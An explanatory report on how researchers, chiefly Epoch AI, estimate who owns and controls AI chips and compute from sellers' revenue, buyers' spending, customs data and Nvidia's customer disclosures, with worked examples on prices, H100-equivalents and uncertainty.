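# Using spending and procurement data to track who controls AI chips and compute

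## What purchase records can say about control of compute

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it is in data centres full of AI chips, which are processors built for this work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies seldom disclose how many of these chips they have bought, so researchers estimate the numbers from records of purchases and sales, such as company accounts, government contracts and customs entries. The public estimates are recent. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, published its figures on chip sales and chip owners earlier in 2026, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added figures on chip users in September.

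### Why anyone tracks compute

The argument for tracking compute predates these estimates. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set it out at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as one of the first to see the point. They compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, but not a chip, and a chip running one firm's job cannot run another's at the same time. Outsiders can count chips and look up their speed, but they have no good measure of talent.

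Few firms can make AI chips. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, produces the large majority of the most advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks three things that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all need for their AI chips: TSMC's wafers, TSMC's packaging, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

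AI chips and data centres cost so much that spending on them leaves traces in somebody's accounts. *What you need to know about AI chips* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the price of one chip at tens of thousands of dollars. For the whole Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, Epoch AI gives a capital cost of $35 billion and computing power equal to roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $50,000 per H100 equivalent.

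Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute a given result requires, that some dangerous specialised models need little of it, and that a single copy of a trained model can run on a small number of chips. Compute data are therefore much more useful for finding the firms that can train the largest models than for finding everyone who runs one. They list public information on compute as one of four ways for governments to see who is developing advanced AI, but say it is too coarse to be enough on its own. Since most AI development takes place on rented chips, they also discuss making cloud companies identify their customers and report heavy use. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

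### The records

Outside researchers work mainly with five kinds of record, most of which somebody keeps for another purpose:

- Sellers' accounts are the financial reports in which chip makers and cloud companies state their revenue, usually every quarter.
- Buyers' accounts are the reports in which companies state their costs and their capital expenditure, meaning what they spend on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips.
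- Government contract databases list what public agencies have agreed to buy, from whom and for how much.
- Customs data are border authorities' entries for goods, and because the exporting and the importing country each record the same shipment, a researcher can compare the two, as Juniewicz does in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.
- Analysts' estimates are figures for a company's purchases from financial analysts or from research firms such as Omdia, which publish only part of their work.

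### One chip through its chain of sales

Before an Nvidia GPU runs jobs for OpenAI, Nvidia designs the chip, pays TSMC to make it, and sells it to a server builder such as Dell or Foxconn. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to the builder, so the date in its accounts is earlier than the date the chip reaches a data centre. Nvidia reports this revenue in its Data Center segment, which it divides into Compute and Networking. According to Epoch AI, even Compute covers slightly more than chips, since it includes some software and cloud services.

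A server builder installs an Nvidia chip in a server and sells the server to a cloud owner such as Microsoft, which makes Microsoft an indirect customer of Nvidia. The builder reports the sale as its own revenue, so adding its revenue to Nvidia's counts the chip twice. If the server crosses a border on the way, customs agencies on both sides also record it.

Microsoft records an AI server as capital expenditure, in one total with land, buildings and ordinary computers. Epoch AI points out that none of the hyperscalers (the largest data-centre operators, here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) reports how much of its capital expenditure goes to AI. The server must then be installed before it can be used. For its model of OpenAI's compute, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip starts working 1.5 to 6 months after Nvidia sells it.

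Microsoft now rents the chip to OpenAI, and the rent is revenue for Microsoft and a cost for OpenAI. Microsoft counts contracted revenue it has not yet earned in its backlog, which US companies report as remaining performance obligations. OpenAI is a private company, so the public learns about its side of the deal from press reports and occasional disclosures. Suppliers much further back in the chain occasionally disclose information about the renter too. Nvidia wrote in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

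The last sale is of model access. A customer pays OpenAI for a subscription, or for each use through a programming interface (API), and never rents a chip, so the customer's books show a software expense. When a cloud company sells the access, how the revenue is recorded depends on its contract with the developer. Anthropic counts all the revenue from its models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services as its own and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft products that ran its models, and did not pay for the compute. Estimating the chips used for each developer from its revenue would therefore produce a different error for each. Government agencies can buy servers, cloud services or model access, and their contracts usually go into a public database.

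The supply chain is shorter when a cloud company designs its own chips. Google designs its TPUs and has bought them through suppliers, chiefly Broadcom, for its own data centres. There is no sale between chip designer and cloud owner, so the record to look for is Broadcom's revenue. Less evidence is available on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Epoch AI has the least confidence in its estimates for them.

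### Four meanings of control

"Control" of a chip can mean owning it, operating it, having a contract to use it, or being able to deny it to others. In the example, Microsoft owns and operates the GPU, and OpenAI has a contract to use it. Microsoft, Nvidia and the US government can each deny the GPU to someone.

Purchase records are best at showing ownership, because a sale normally transfers title. But the first buyer may be a server builder, and the legal owner may be a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that investors set up to own and finance assets that another company uses. Chips can also serve as security for a loan. In such cases, Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial tests, and may credit an AI company with compute it owns jointly with outside investors. It credits rented compute to the cloud company that provides it. Its figures are therefore estimates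 of who holds chips in practice, and it advises against using them to value a company's assets.

The operator runs the machines and decides which jobs go on them. Sastry and colleagues give this position the most weight because whoever possesses a chip configures its network connection and can simply unplug it. The owner and operator are often the same firm, but a purchase record does not establish that. Microsoft, for example, also rents capacity from neoclouds, newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, and then rents it to its own customers. A payment from Microsoft to a neocloud shows that Microsoft has bought the use of some capacity, but the contract determines which company schedules the work on it.

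Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) warns that most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do not own the chips they use. They usually have a contract to use them. Cloud bills and contracted backlog are evidence of this kind of control when a company publishes them or a journalist obtains them. The chips may also be outside the user's country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on China and technology, counts both the chips inside China and those abroad that Chinese users can reach remotely, and names remote access as one of its two largest sources of uncertainty. A contract can also give a developer very little control over the chips. Epoch AI notes that when a cloud company runs a developer's model for the cloud's own customers, the developer may earn money from those chips but be unable to move them to research.

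The power to deny chips to others is the hardest kind of control to find in spending data. An operator can cut off a customer if the contract allows it. A chip maker that cannot meet all its orders chooses whom to supply first. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that production for one buyer can displace production for another, because the leading US chips compete for the same scarce wafers, memory or packaging. Governments can forbid a sale. Under US export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security decides on licences to export advanced chips, and Nvidia's H100 and H200 exceeded the performance thresholds almost tenfold when IFP examined them. But a refused licence produces no purchase, so a researcher who finds no sales to a country cannot tell from the accounts whether a government blocked them, nobody wanted the chips, or the chips arrived by an undeclared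 route. Laws, licences and contracts are better evidence of this kind of control than spending totals.

### Purchases this year and chips in place

Most accounts cover a period, such as a quarter's revenue or a year's capital expenditure. A company can lead in what it buys over a period (a flow) but trail in what it has at a given date (a stock), or the reverse. In this invented example, two firms buy the same type of chip and install it immediately.

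| | Firm A | Firm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in place on 1 January | 400,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Chips bought during the year | 100,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Chips in place on 31 December | 500,000 | 400,000 | 900,000 |
| Share of the year's purchases | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Share of chips in place at year's end | 56% | 44% | 100% |

Firm B bought three of every four chips, but Firm A still has the larger fleet. The number of chips each firm holds (the stock) is the figure to use for judging which can run the bigger job on 31 December. The number each bought (the flow) is more useful for guessing about next year, because B will overtake A if both firms repeat their purchases. Epoch AI's ownership data has separate tables for cumulative holdings and quarterly acquisitions.

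A researcher can estimate the stock of chips in service by adding up past purchases and subtracting the chips that have gone out of service. The subtraction is difficult because companies rarely announce that they have scrapped a chip. Epoch AI leaves it out and argues that the error is small while sales grow fast. This holds for the world as a whole if purchases double every year, because the last two years then account for three-quarters of all the chips ever bought, and few of those will have worn out. The error can be larger for a single firm that bought early. Suppose that 100,000 of Firm A's oldest chips had failed by December. Both firms would then have 400,000, but the estimate would still show A ahead by 100,000.

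### The H100-equivalent

Real fleets mix many types of chip, so a plain count is of little use. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, which takes its name from the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's definition,

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100).

The H100's specified speed is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, where "8-bit" is the length of the numbers in the calculation. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about 0.66 of an H100. Epoch chose 8-bit speed because it understands that the major developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference (running a finished model). For chips that cannot calculate in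 8 bits, it uses their 16-bit speed.

The unit's main weakness is that it measures only peak arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 contains the same processor die as the H100, and each counts as one. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the H200 141 gigabytes of memory, read at up to 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. A language model has to fetch its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes, so the H200 is better for inference, and two owners with equal totals may be able to serve quite different numbers of users. ChinaTalk raises the same objection and adds that the unit also omits software, but uses it anyway for lack of a better one.

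Networking is missing too. A large training job runs on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and a chip does no work while it waits for data, however fast its specification. In November 2026 Epoch published an Inference Performance Index that covers both memory and communication between chips. The choice of measure matters a good deal. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

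H100-equivalents also do not account for utilisation, the share of its peak performance that a chip achieves in practice. An owner of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation gets the same amount of computation as an owner of 80,000 at 50%. Chip invoices do not show utilisation, and the purchase price is the same however much the chip is used.

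## Counting chips from sellers' revenue

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database that first appeared in January 2026, estimates how many AI chips each designer has sold. The estimates start from revenue for Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese designer Cambricon, but Epoch needs other evidence for Google, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch tries to count chips when they are delivered, before they are installed.

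### Nvidia's revenue

Epoch AI begins with the compute revenue in Nvidia's Data Center segment and deducts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. It ignores networking revenue, which comes from the cables and switches that connect chips. It then divides the remainder among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers tell investors. For example, Nvidia disclosed that Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's Hopper generation, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue. In the next quarter it was nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue. The last input is an average price for each model:

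units of a model = compute revenue × that model's share of the revenue ÷ its average price

Multiplying the number of units by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives H100-equivalents. The ratio is about 2.5 for the B300, the Blackwell chip that made up most of Nvidia's sales by late 2025.

Nobody outside Nvidia knows the shares or prices exactly, so Epoch AI gives each of them a range. It then uses Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates the number of chips. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. In its January 2026 table, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300 chips from July to September 2025, with a 90% interval of 461,000 to 638,000.

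### An example

NVIDIA (2026) reported $60.4 billion of data-centre compute revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026. If all of it came from chips, the company sold about 1.5 million chips at an average price of $40,000, or about 2.0 million at $30,000. Both prices are illustrative. If every chip was a B300, those totals equal 3.8 million and 5.1 million H100-equivalents.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

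| Assumption | Chips | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All $60.4 billion from chips at $40,000 | 1.51 million | |
| Price is $30,000 | 2.01 million | +33% |
| 5% of the revenue is software and cloud services | 1.43 million | −5% |
| A fifth of the revenue is from a $30,000 chip | 1.61 million | +7% |
| Networking revenue of $14.8 billion included by mistake | 1.88 million | +25% |

Most of the uncertainty in the chip count comes from the price. The top of Epoch AI's price range for the B300, $38,000 to $49,000, is 1.29 times the bottom, and the top of its interval for the number of B300s is 1.38 times the bottom.

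Researchers may find it harder to keep networking revenue out of their chip counts in future. Nvidia reported the $60.4 billion figure under its old categories, and it now splits data-centre revenue by type of customer. If Nvidia stops publishing compute revenue separately, they will have to estimate networking revenue, which was a fifth of data-centre revenue in that quarter and had tripled in a year.

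The split between generations affects computing power more than the table suggests. At $25,000 each, $10 billion buys 400,000 H100s. At $43,000 each, it buys only 233,000 B300s, but these have as much computing power as about 590,000 H100s. A researcher who assigns B300 revenue to the H100 will therefore overestimate the number of chips and underestimate their total computing power.

The dates are also slightly inexact because Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not match calendar quarters. Epoch AI assumes that chips sell at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. In the example, 65 of the fiscal quarter's 91 days fell before April, so 71% of its chips would be assigned to the first calendar quarter. If sales were rising, that share is slightly too high.

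### The evidence on prices

Nvidia may not have published a list price for a flagship AI product since 2020, so Epoch AI collects prices from the press and analysts, and these prices vary. In March 2024, CNBC reported that analysts generally put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. In September 2024, SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that Nvidia was selling it for $20,000 to $23,000.

Some of the disagreement is about what the price includes. One estimate of component costs suggests that a server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the eight chips alone. Other companies assemble most of the servers, but Nvidia sells some complete ones, so its compute revenue includes some parts that are not chips. Epoch allows for this by widening its price ranges. Its shared range for the H100 and H200 is $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. Its range for the B200 is $33,000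 to $42,000, and it calls the width of that range "somewhat unprincipled".

### Nvidia's own counts

Nvidia has occasionally said how many chips it has shipped. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, for $100 billion, and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, both excluding China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. For the same period, Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

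The Hopper estimate is about 8% too high and the Blackwell estimate is 15% too low. The errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 2% below Huang's. In H100-equivalents, the shortfall is about 7%, because each Blackwell chip counts as two and a half Hoppers.

The Hopper comparison is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch had already raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025, partly in response to Huang's figures. Epoch estimates Nvidia's revenue from Hopper chips at about $126 billion. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, the price Huang's figures imply, or 4.2 million at about $30,000 each. Rounding, server parts and sales of a cheaper chip called the L40 could each explain some of the gap. Epoch did not try to fully resolve the Blackwell difference.

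Epoch AI publishes the code for its Nvidia, AMD and TPU models. Epoch reports in the changelog that it fixed a bug that had made the Nvidia model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, and so count too few chips.

### AMD and Cambricon

For AMD, the revenue from AI chips is uncertain as well as the price. AMD reports one data-centre total that combines its Instinct AI chips and its ordinary server processors. Epoch AI has one firm annual figure, AMD's statement that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and has to estimate the AI share for most quarters. In the second quarter of 2025, AMD's data-centre revenue was $3.24 billion and Epoch put the AI share at 25% to 40%, which gives $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion of AI chip revenue to divide by price.

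Cambricon discloses how many chips it sells, so Epoch can calculate their average price from the company's revenue. Cambricon sold 117,436 units of all kinds in 2025. Epoch subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip. Dividing revenue by units gives an average price of about 58,800 yuan ($8,500), 26% higher in yuan than in 2024. Epoch suggests that ByteDance, apparently the main buyer in 2024, had received a steep discount. If Cambricon had published only its revenue, anyone using the 2024 price for 2025 would have counted about 26% too many chips.

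### Google's TPUs

For most of their history, Google's TPUs had no market price. Epoch AI uses Broadcom's accounts to estimate what Google spends on them. Broadcom does part of the design work and orders the chips from TSMC.

In its 2024 financial year, Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors. Its managers said custom AI chips were roughly 65% to 70% of this revenue, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion, and the rest was networking. Google and Meta were the two main customers for the custom chips. Because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed its spending with Broadcom, which was about $1 billion. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. The same approach gives about $12 billion for 2025.

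Epoch then builds up a price from the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. Epoch's central estimate of the margin is 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%, and its median price estimate is $12,000. Outside estimates of the price include $8,000 and $13,000. At $8,000, Google would have received 50% more chips for the same money than at $12,000.

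In the January 2026 table, Epoch AI's entries for January to early November 2025 add up to about 2.35 million TPUs, or 2.2 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in compute to 2 million H100s. That is double the compute shipped in the previous quarter and almost as much as in those ten months of 2025.

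Broadcom's revenue has also become harder to divide by customer. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports $16.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026. By then, Broadcom was increasing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, so subtracting one customer's disclosed spending no longer isolates Google's. For Broadcom's second fiscal quarter of 2026, Epoch AI assumed that TPUs were 85% of custom-chip revenue. It estimated 441,000 TPUs for the first calendar quarter, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000. The upper end is 2.4 times the lower, a much wider range than for the B300.

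### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon does not publish a quarterly revenue figure for Trainium, and no supplier's accounts provide a substitute like Broadcom's. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025, and said it was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. In February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", which meant the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8.

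An alternative calculation by Epoch AI shows how such an error can arise. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggest that about 714,000 Trainium2 chips were at New Carlisle at the end of 2025 and 320,000 at a second site in Mississippi. To estimate the world total from these sites, Epoch has to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips they hold (70% to 85%) and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic uses (60% to 90%). The result is 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure falls within this interval, near the bottom. The count at the two sites is a good minimum, and most of the uncertainty is about the number of chips elsewhere.

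Epoch now uses Amazon's figure of 1.4 million chips for the end of 2025. Epoch suggests the figure could be off by perhaps 10%, because "landed" could mean either delivered or operating, and because Amazon seems to have been describing early February. Epoch had no estimate for the newer Trainium3 in February 2026, so its total for Amazon may be too low. Estimates for Amazon's older chips in 2024 run from 200,000 to 1 million, but these chips are so slow that even a million would provide only about a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's own chips.

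### Huawei's Ascend

For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI has no revenue model and combines other analysts' counts. They differ widely for 2025:

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | about 200,000 | about 600,000 |

The US Commerce Department put the total for all Ascend chips at just 200,000, though Epoch thinks this may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Epoch follows SemiAnalysis most closely because its work is the most detailed. The chips' speed is also uncertain, as published figures for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

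Epoch AI's total for 2025 is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. This interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's counts, converted at Epoch's average speeds, fall below it at about 390,000. Epoch warns in the notes to its table that the ranges for Huawei's unit numbers should not be taken too literally.

Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates, because Nvidia reports compute revenue, analysts and journalists cover it extensively, and the estimates can be checked against Huang's statements. It has the least confidence in Trainium. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Amazon's announcement has since removed much of the doubt about Trainium2, and Ascend now seems at least as uncertain, judging by how widely the available evidence varies.

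### Spending is a poor guide to compute

These estimates also show how much less some buyers pay for the same computing power. The table divides Epoch AI's approximate prices by each chip's speed.

| Chip | Approximate price | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
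| Google TPUv7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,100 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |

Google pays less than a third as much per unit of compute for its TPUv7s as a buyer of Nvidia's B300s does. Google avoids Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% by designing the chip itself, although it still pays Broadcom's margin and its own design costs. Ranking companies by chip spending would therefore place Google and Amazon too low. The H20 is a version of the Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules for China. It brought in about 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue while the company could sell it, but added very little computing power by this measure.

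### Checking against components

A chip cannot leave the factory without its parts, so the supply of parts limits how many chips there can be. Epoch AI multiplies its chip counts by the parts each chip needs, allows for the parts that manufacturers lose in production, and compares the result with world supply. For packaging, the step in which TSMC joins the processor and its memory on one base, the calculation is:

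packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

A similar method works for high-bandwidth memory, using the gigabytes per chip and the price per gigabyte. Epoch also adjusts the dates to account for the roughly eight weeks between TSMC packaging a chip and its designer selling it.

By this calculation, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98% of TSMC's packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. If Epoch's chip counts for those quarters were much too low, TSMC would have had to package more chips than it had capacity for. But the capacity figures are also uncertain. Industry reports put TSMC's capacity at the end of 2024 at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month. This check also cannot reveal a count that is too high, because unused capacity would look the same as capacity used by other customers.

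Over all of 2025, the four companies used about 87% of packaging capacity and 90% of the $35 billion market for high-bandwidth memory, but only about 10% of advanced wafers, so wafer supply barely constrains the estimates. Epoch takes the number of chips from its sales database, so the component figures are not an independent count. They do add independent evidence on supply, mainly from TSMC and the memory makers.

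The work on components also covers chips that sales revenue misses. After the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 stock. Dividing that by Epoch's estimate of the production cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Independent reports give the same range, which suggests that the cost estimates are about right. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. No customer had these chips, and Nvidia had no revenue from them.

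### The world total and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, but its Nvidia data stopped in October 2025. With the rest of the year included, Epoch AI now estimates about 20 million by the end of 2025, including more than 10 million sold that year.

The essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, fewer than had been sold. The estimate assumes that chips take one quarter to go from sale to use. *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch analysis, gives a world total of 20.2 million for 31 March 2026. That is close to the number sold by the end of December, which is consistent with a delay of one quarter.

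Some of the errors behind these totals cancel out, since Epoch may overestimate one chip and underestimate another. But if its Nvidia price is too high in every quarter, that error won't cancel out, and Nvidia accounted for over 60% of the compute in the January data. Epoch also leaves out some designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, which it thinks together probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

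The world total still includes chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI thinks chips typically last three to six years, so some from 2022 may already be out of service. But the chips in the January table that were sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Even if owners had scrapped all of them, the total for the end of 2025 would fall by only 8%.

Epoch AI measures growth by fitting a trend to the compute sold in each quarter. In January 2026, it reported that quarterly sales had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months (six to eight). Its October 2026 update found that sales had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The earlier estimate includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold as Nvidia's H100 came into wide use.

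The stock can grow faster than sales for a while if it starts small. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. Sales growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may only be a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

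## Assigning chips to owners

Once researchers have estimated how many chips each designer sold, they can try to divide the chips among the companies that hold them. Epoch AI does this in its AI Chip Owners dataset, which covers purchases from 2022 to the end of 2025. Google keeps nearly all of its TPUs, and Amazon keeps its Trainium chips, so those are easy to assign. Nvidia's chips are much harder to assign because Nvidia rarely says who bought them.

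### Nvidia's direct customers

US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name that customer. In Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 26 April 2026, three direct customers account for 21%, 17% and 16% of total revenue, or about $44 billion between them. The annual figures in the table come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), and the July figure comes from the next quarterly filing by Nvidia (2026). Libnanews (2026), a Lebanese news site, reported the October figures.

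| Period | Direct customers with at least 10% of revenue | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | 13% | 13% |
| Year to January 2025 | 12%, 11%, 11% | 34% |
| Year to January 2026 | 22%, 14% | 36% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 21%, 17%, 16% | 54% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 16% | 16% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | reportedly 14%, 11%, 11% | 36% |

Nvidia counts distributors, server builders and system integrators as direct customers. Cloud companies and AI developers can be direct customers, if they buy from Nvidia themselves, or indirect customers, if they buy through other companies. The customer at 21% could therefore be a cloud company buying for itself or a server builder filling orders for many owners. Microsoft could be the final buyer of some chips in each of the three totals without being any of the three customers.

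According to The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers*, Nvidia's sales increasingly depend on a handful of customers. This is consistent with the annual figures, in which the largest direct customer's share rose from 13% to 22% in two years. But a server builder's share can also rise when it takes business from other builders, even if the final buyers stay the same.

The filings for 2026 show how quickly these shares can change. The customer with 21% of revenue in the quarter to April bought about $17 billion of products, and the customer with 16% in the following quarter bought $15 billion. If they were the same customer, its share for the half-year would be about 18%, but Nvidia reports that the largest share was 16%. The largest direct customer in the spring must therefore have fallen below 10% by the summer.

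Between the same two quarters, revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while revenue from customers headquartered in the United States fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, which it classifies by end customer, rose 13%. One explanation is that large American buyers sent more of their orders through Taiwanese server builders. For the year to January 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

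### Hyperscale revenue and its reclassification

Nvidia's managers have also told investors roughly what share of data-centre revenue comes from "large cloud service providers" or "hyperscalers". Epoch AI takes these statements to include chips that these companies buy through server builders, because direct purchases alone could hardly reach half of the revenue. Nvidia itself has to estimate its revenue from indirect customers, using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources.

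In May 2026 Nvidia began to publish its data-centre revenue in two categories. Hyperscale covers the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, and AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise (ACIE) covers the rest. Gizmodo suggested that Nvidia wanted to persuade investors that it had a wide range of customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the business had grown so large that dividing it would help them understand it.

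Three months later, Nvidia published different figures for the same quarters. It raised its figure for Hyperscale revenue in the quarter to January 2026 from $33.8 billion to $42.2 billion, which increased Hyperscale's share of the unchanged $62.3 billion total from 54% to 68%. In a footnote to the August slides, Nvidia said it had moved one company, which it did not name, from ACIE to Hyperscale "due to a change in their business model" and had revised the earlier quarters to match.

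Subtracting the May figures from the August ones shows how much this company spent each quarter. The table also includes Nvidia's statements from the time, which Epoch AI collected.

| Quarter to | Nvidia's statement at the time | Hyperscale share, May series | Hyperscale share, August series | Revenue moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud providers: roughly 45% | 40% | 51% | $2.8 billion |
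| January 2025 | Large cloud providers: about 50% | 54% | 56% | $0.9 billion |
| April 2025 | Large cloud providers: just under 50% | 45% | 57% | $4.7 billion |
| July 2025 | Large cloud providers: about 50% | 58% | 59% | $0.3 billion |
| October 2025 | None | 59% | 69% | $4.8 billion |
| January 2026 | Top five: slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% | $8.4 billion |
| April 2026 | None | 50% | 57% | $5.2 billion |

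The company's purchases were irregular, but they totalled $18.1 billion over the year to January 2026, or 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's estimates for Amazon and Google are each about as large. Nvidia had been counting this buyer in the same category as industrial firms and smaller cloud providers.

The categories are also inconsistent with Nvidia's earlier statements. For the quarters to July 2024 and April 2025, the hyperscalers' share in the May series is lower than the share Nvidia had previously given for cloud providers alone. It should be higher, because Hyperscale also includes consumer internet companies such as Meta. In May, Nvidia probably left out of Hyperscale at least one company that it had earlier counted as a cloud provider. The August series does not have this problem.

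For the quarter to January 2026, the May series fits better than the August series. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers made up a little over 50% of data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI scaled its estimates for the five to total 53%. The May figure of 54% is close to both. The August figure is 15 points higher than Epoch's, most likely because the company that Nvidia moved was not one of the five. Yet that company accounted for more than 13% of data-centre revenue in the quarter, above the average for the five.

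If so, 53% is still a reasonable figure for the companies in Epoch's dataset. Using 68% instead would assign them another $9 billion of Nvidia's products in a single quarter. That is roughly 450,000 H100-equivalents, assuming 84% of the money went on compute, the same share as in Nvidia's revenue for the year, and the chips were B300s at $43,000 each.

By the same kind of calculation, using H100 prices for the first year, the unnamed company's purchases from February 2024 to January 2026 come to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates for individual companies outside the five are all lower. Its estimate for one of these smaller owners may therefore be too low, or a very large owner may be missing from its list.

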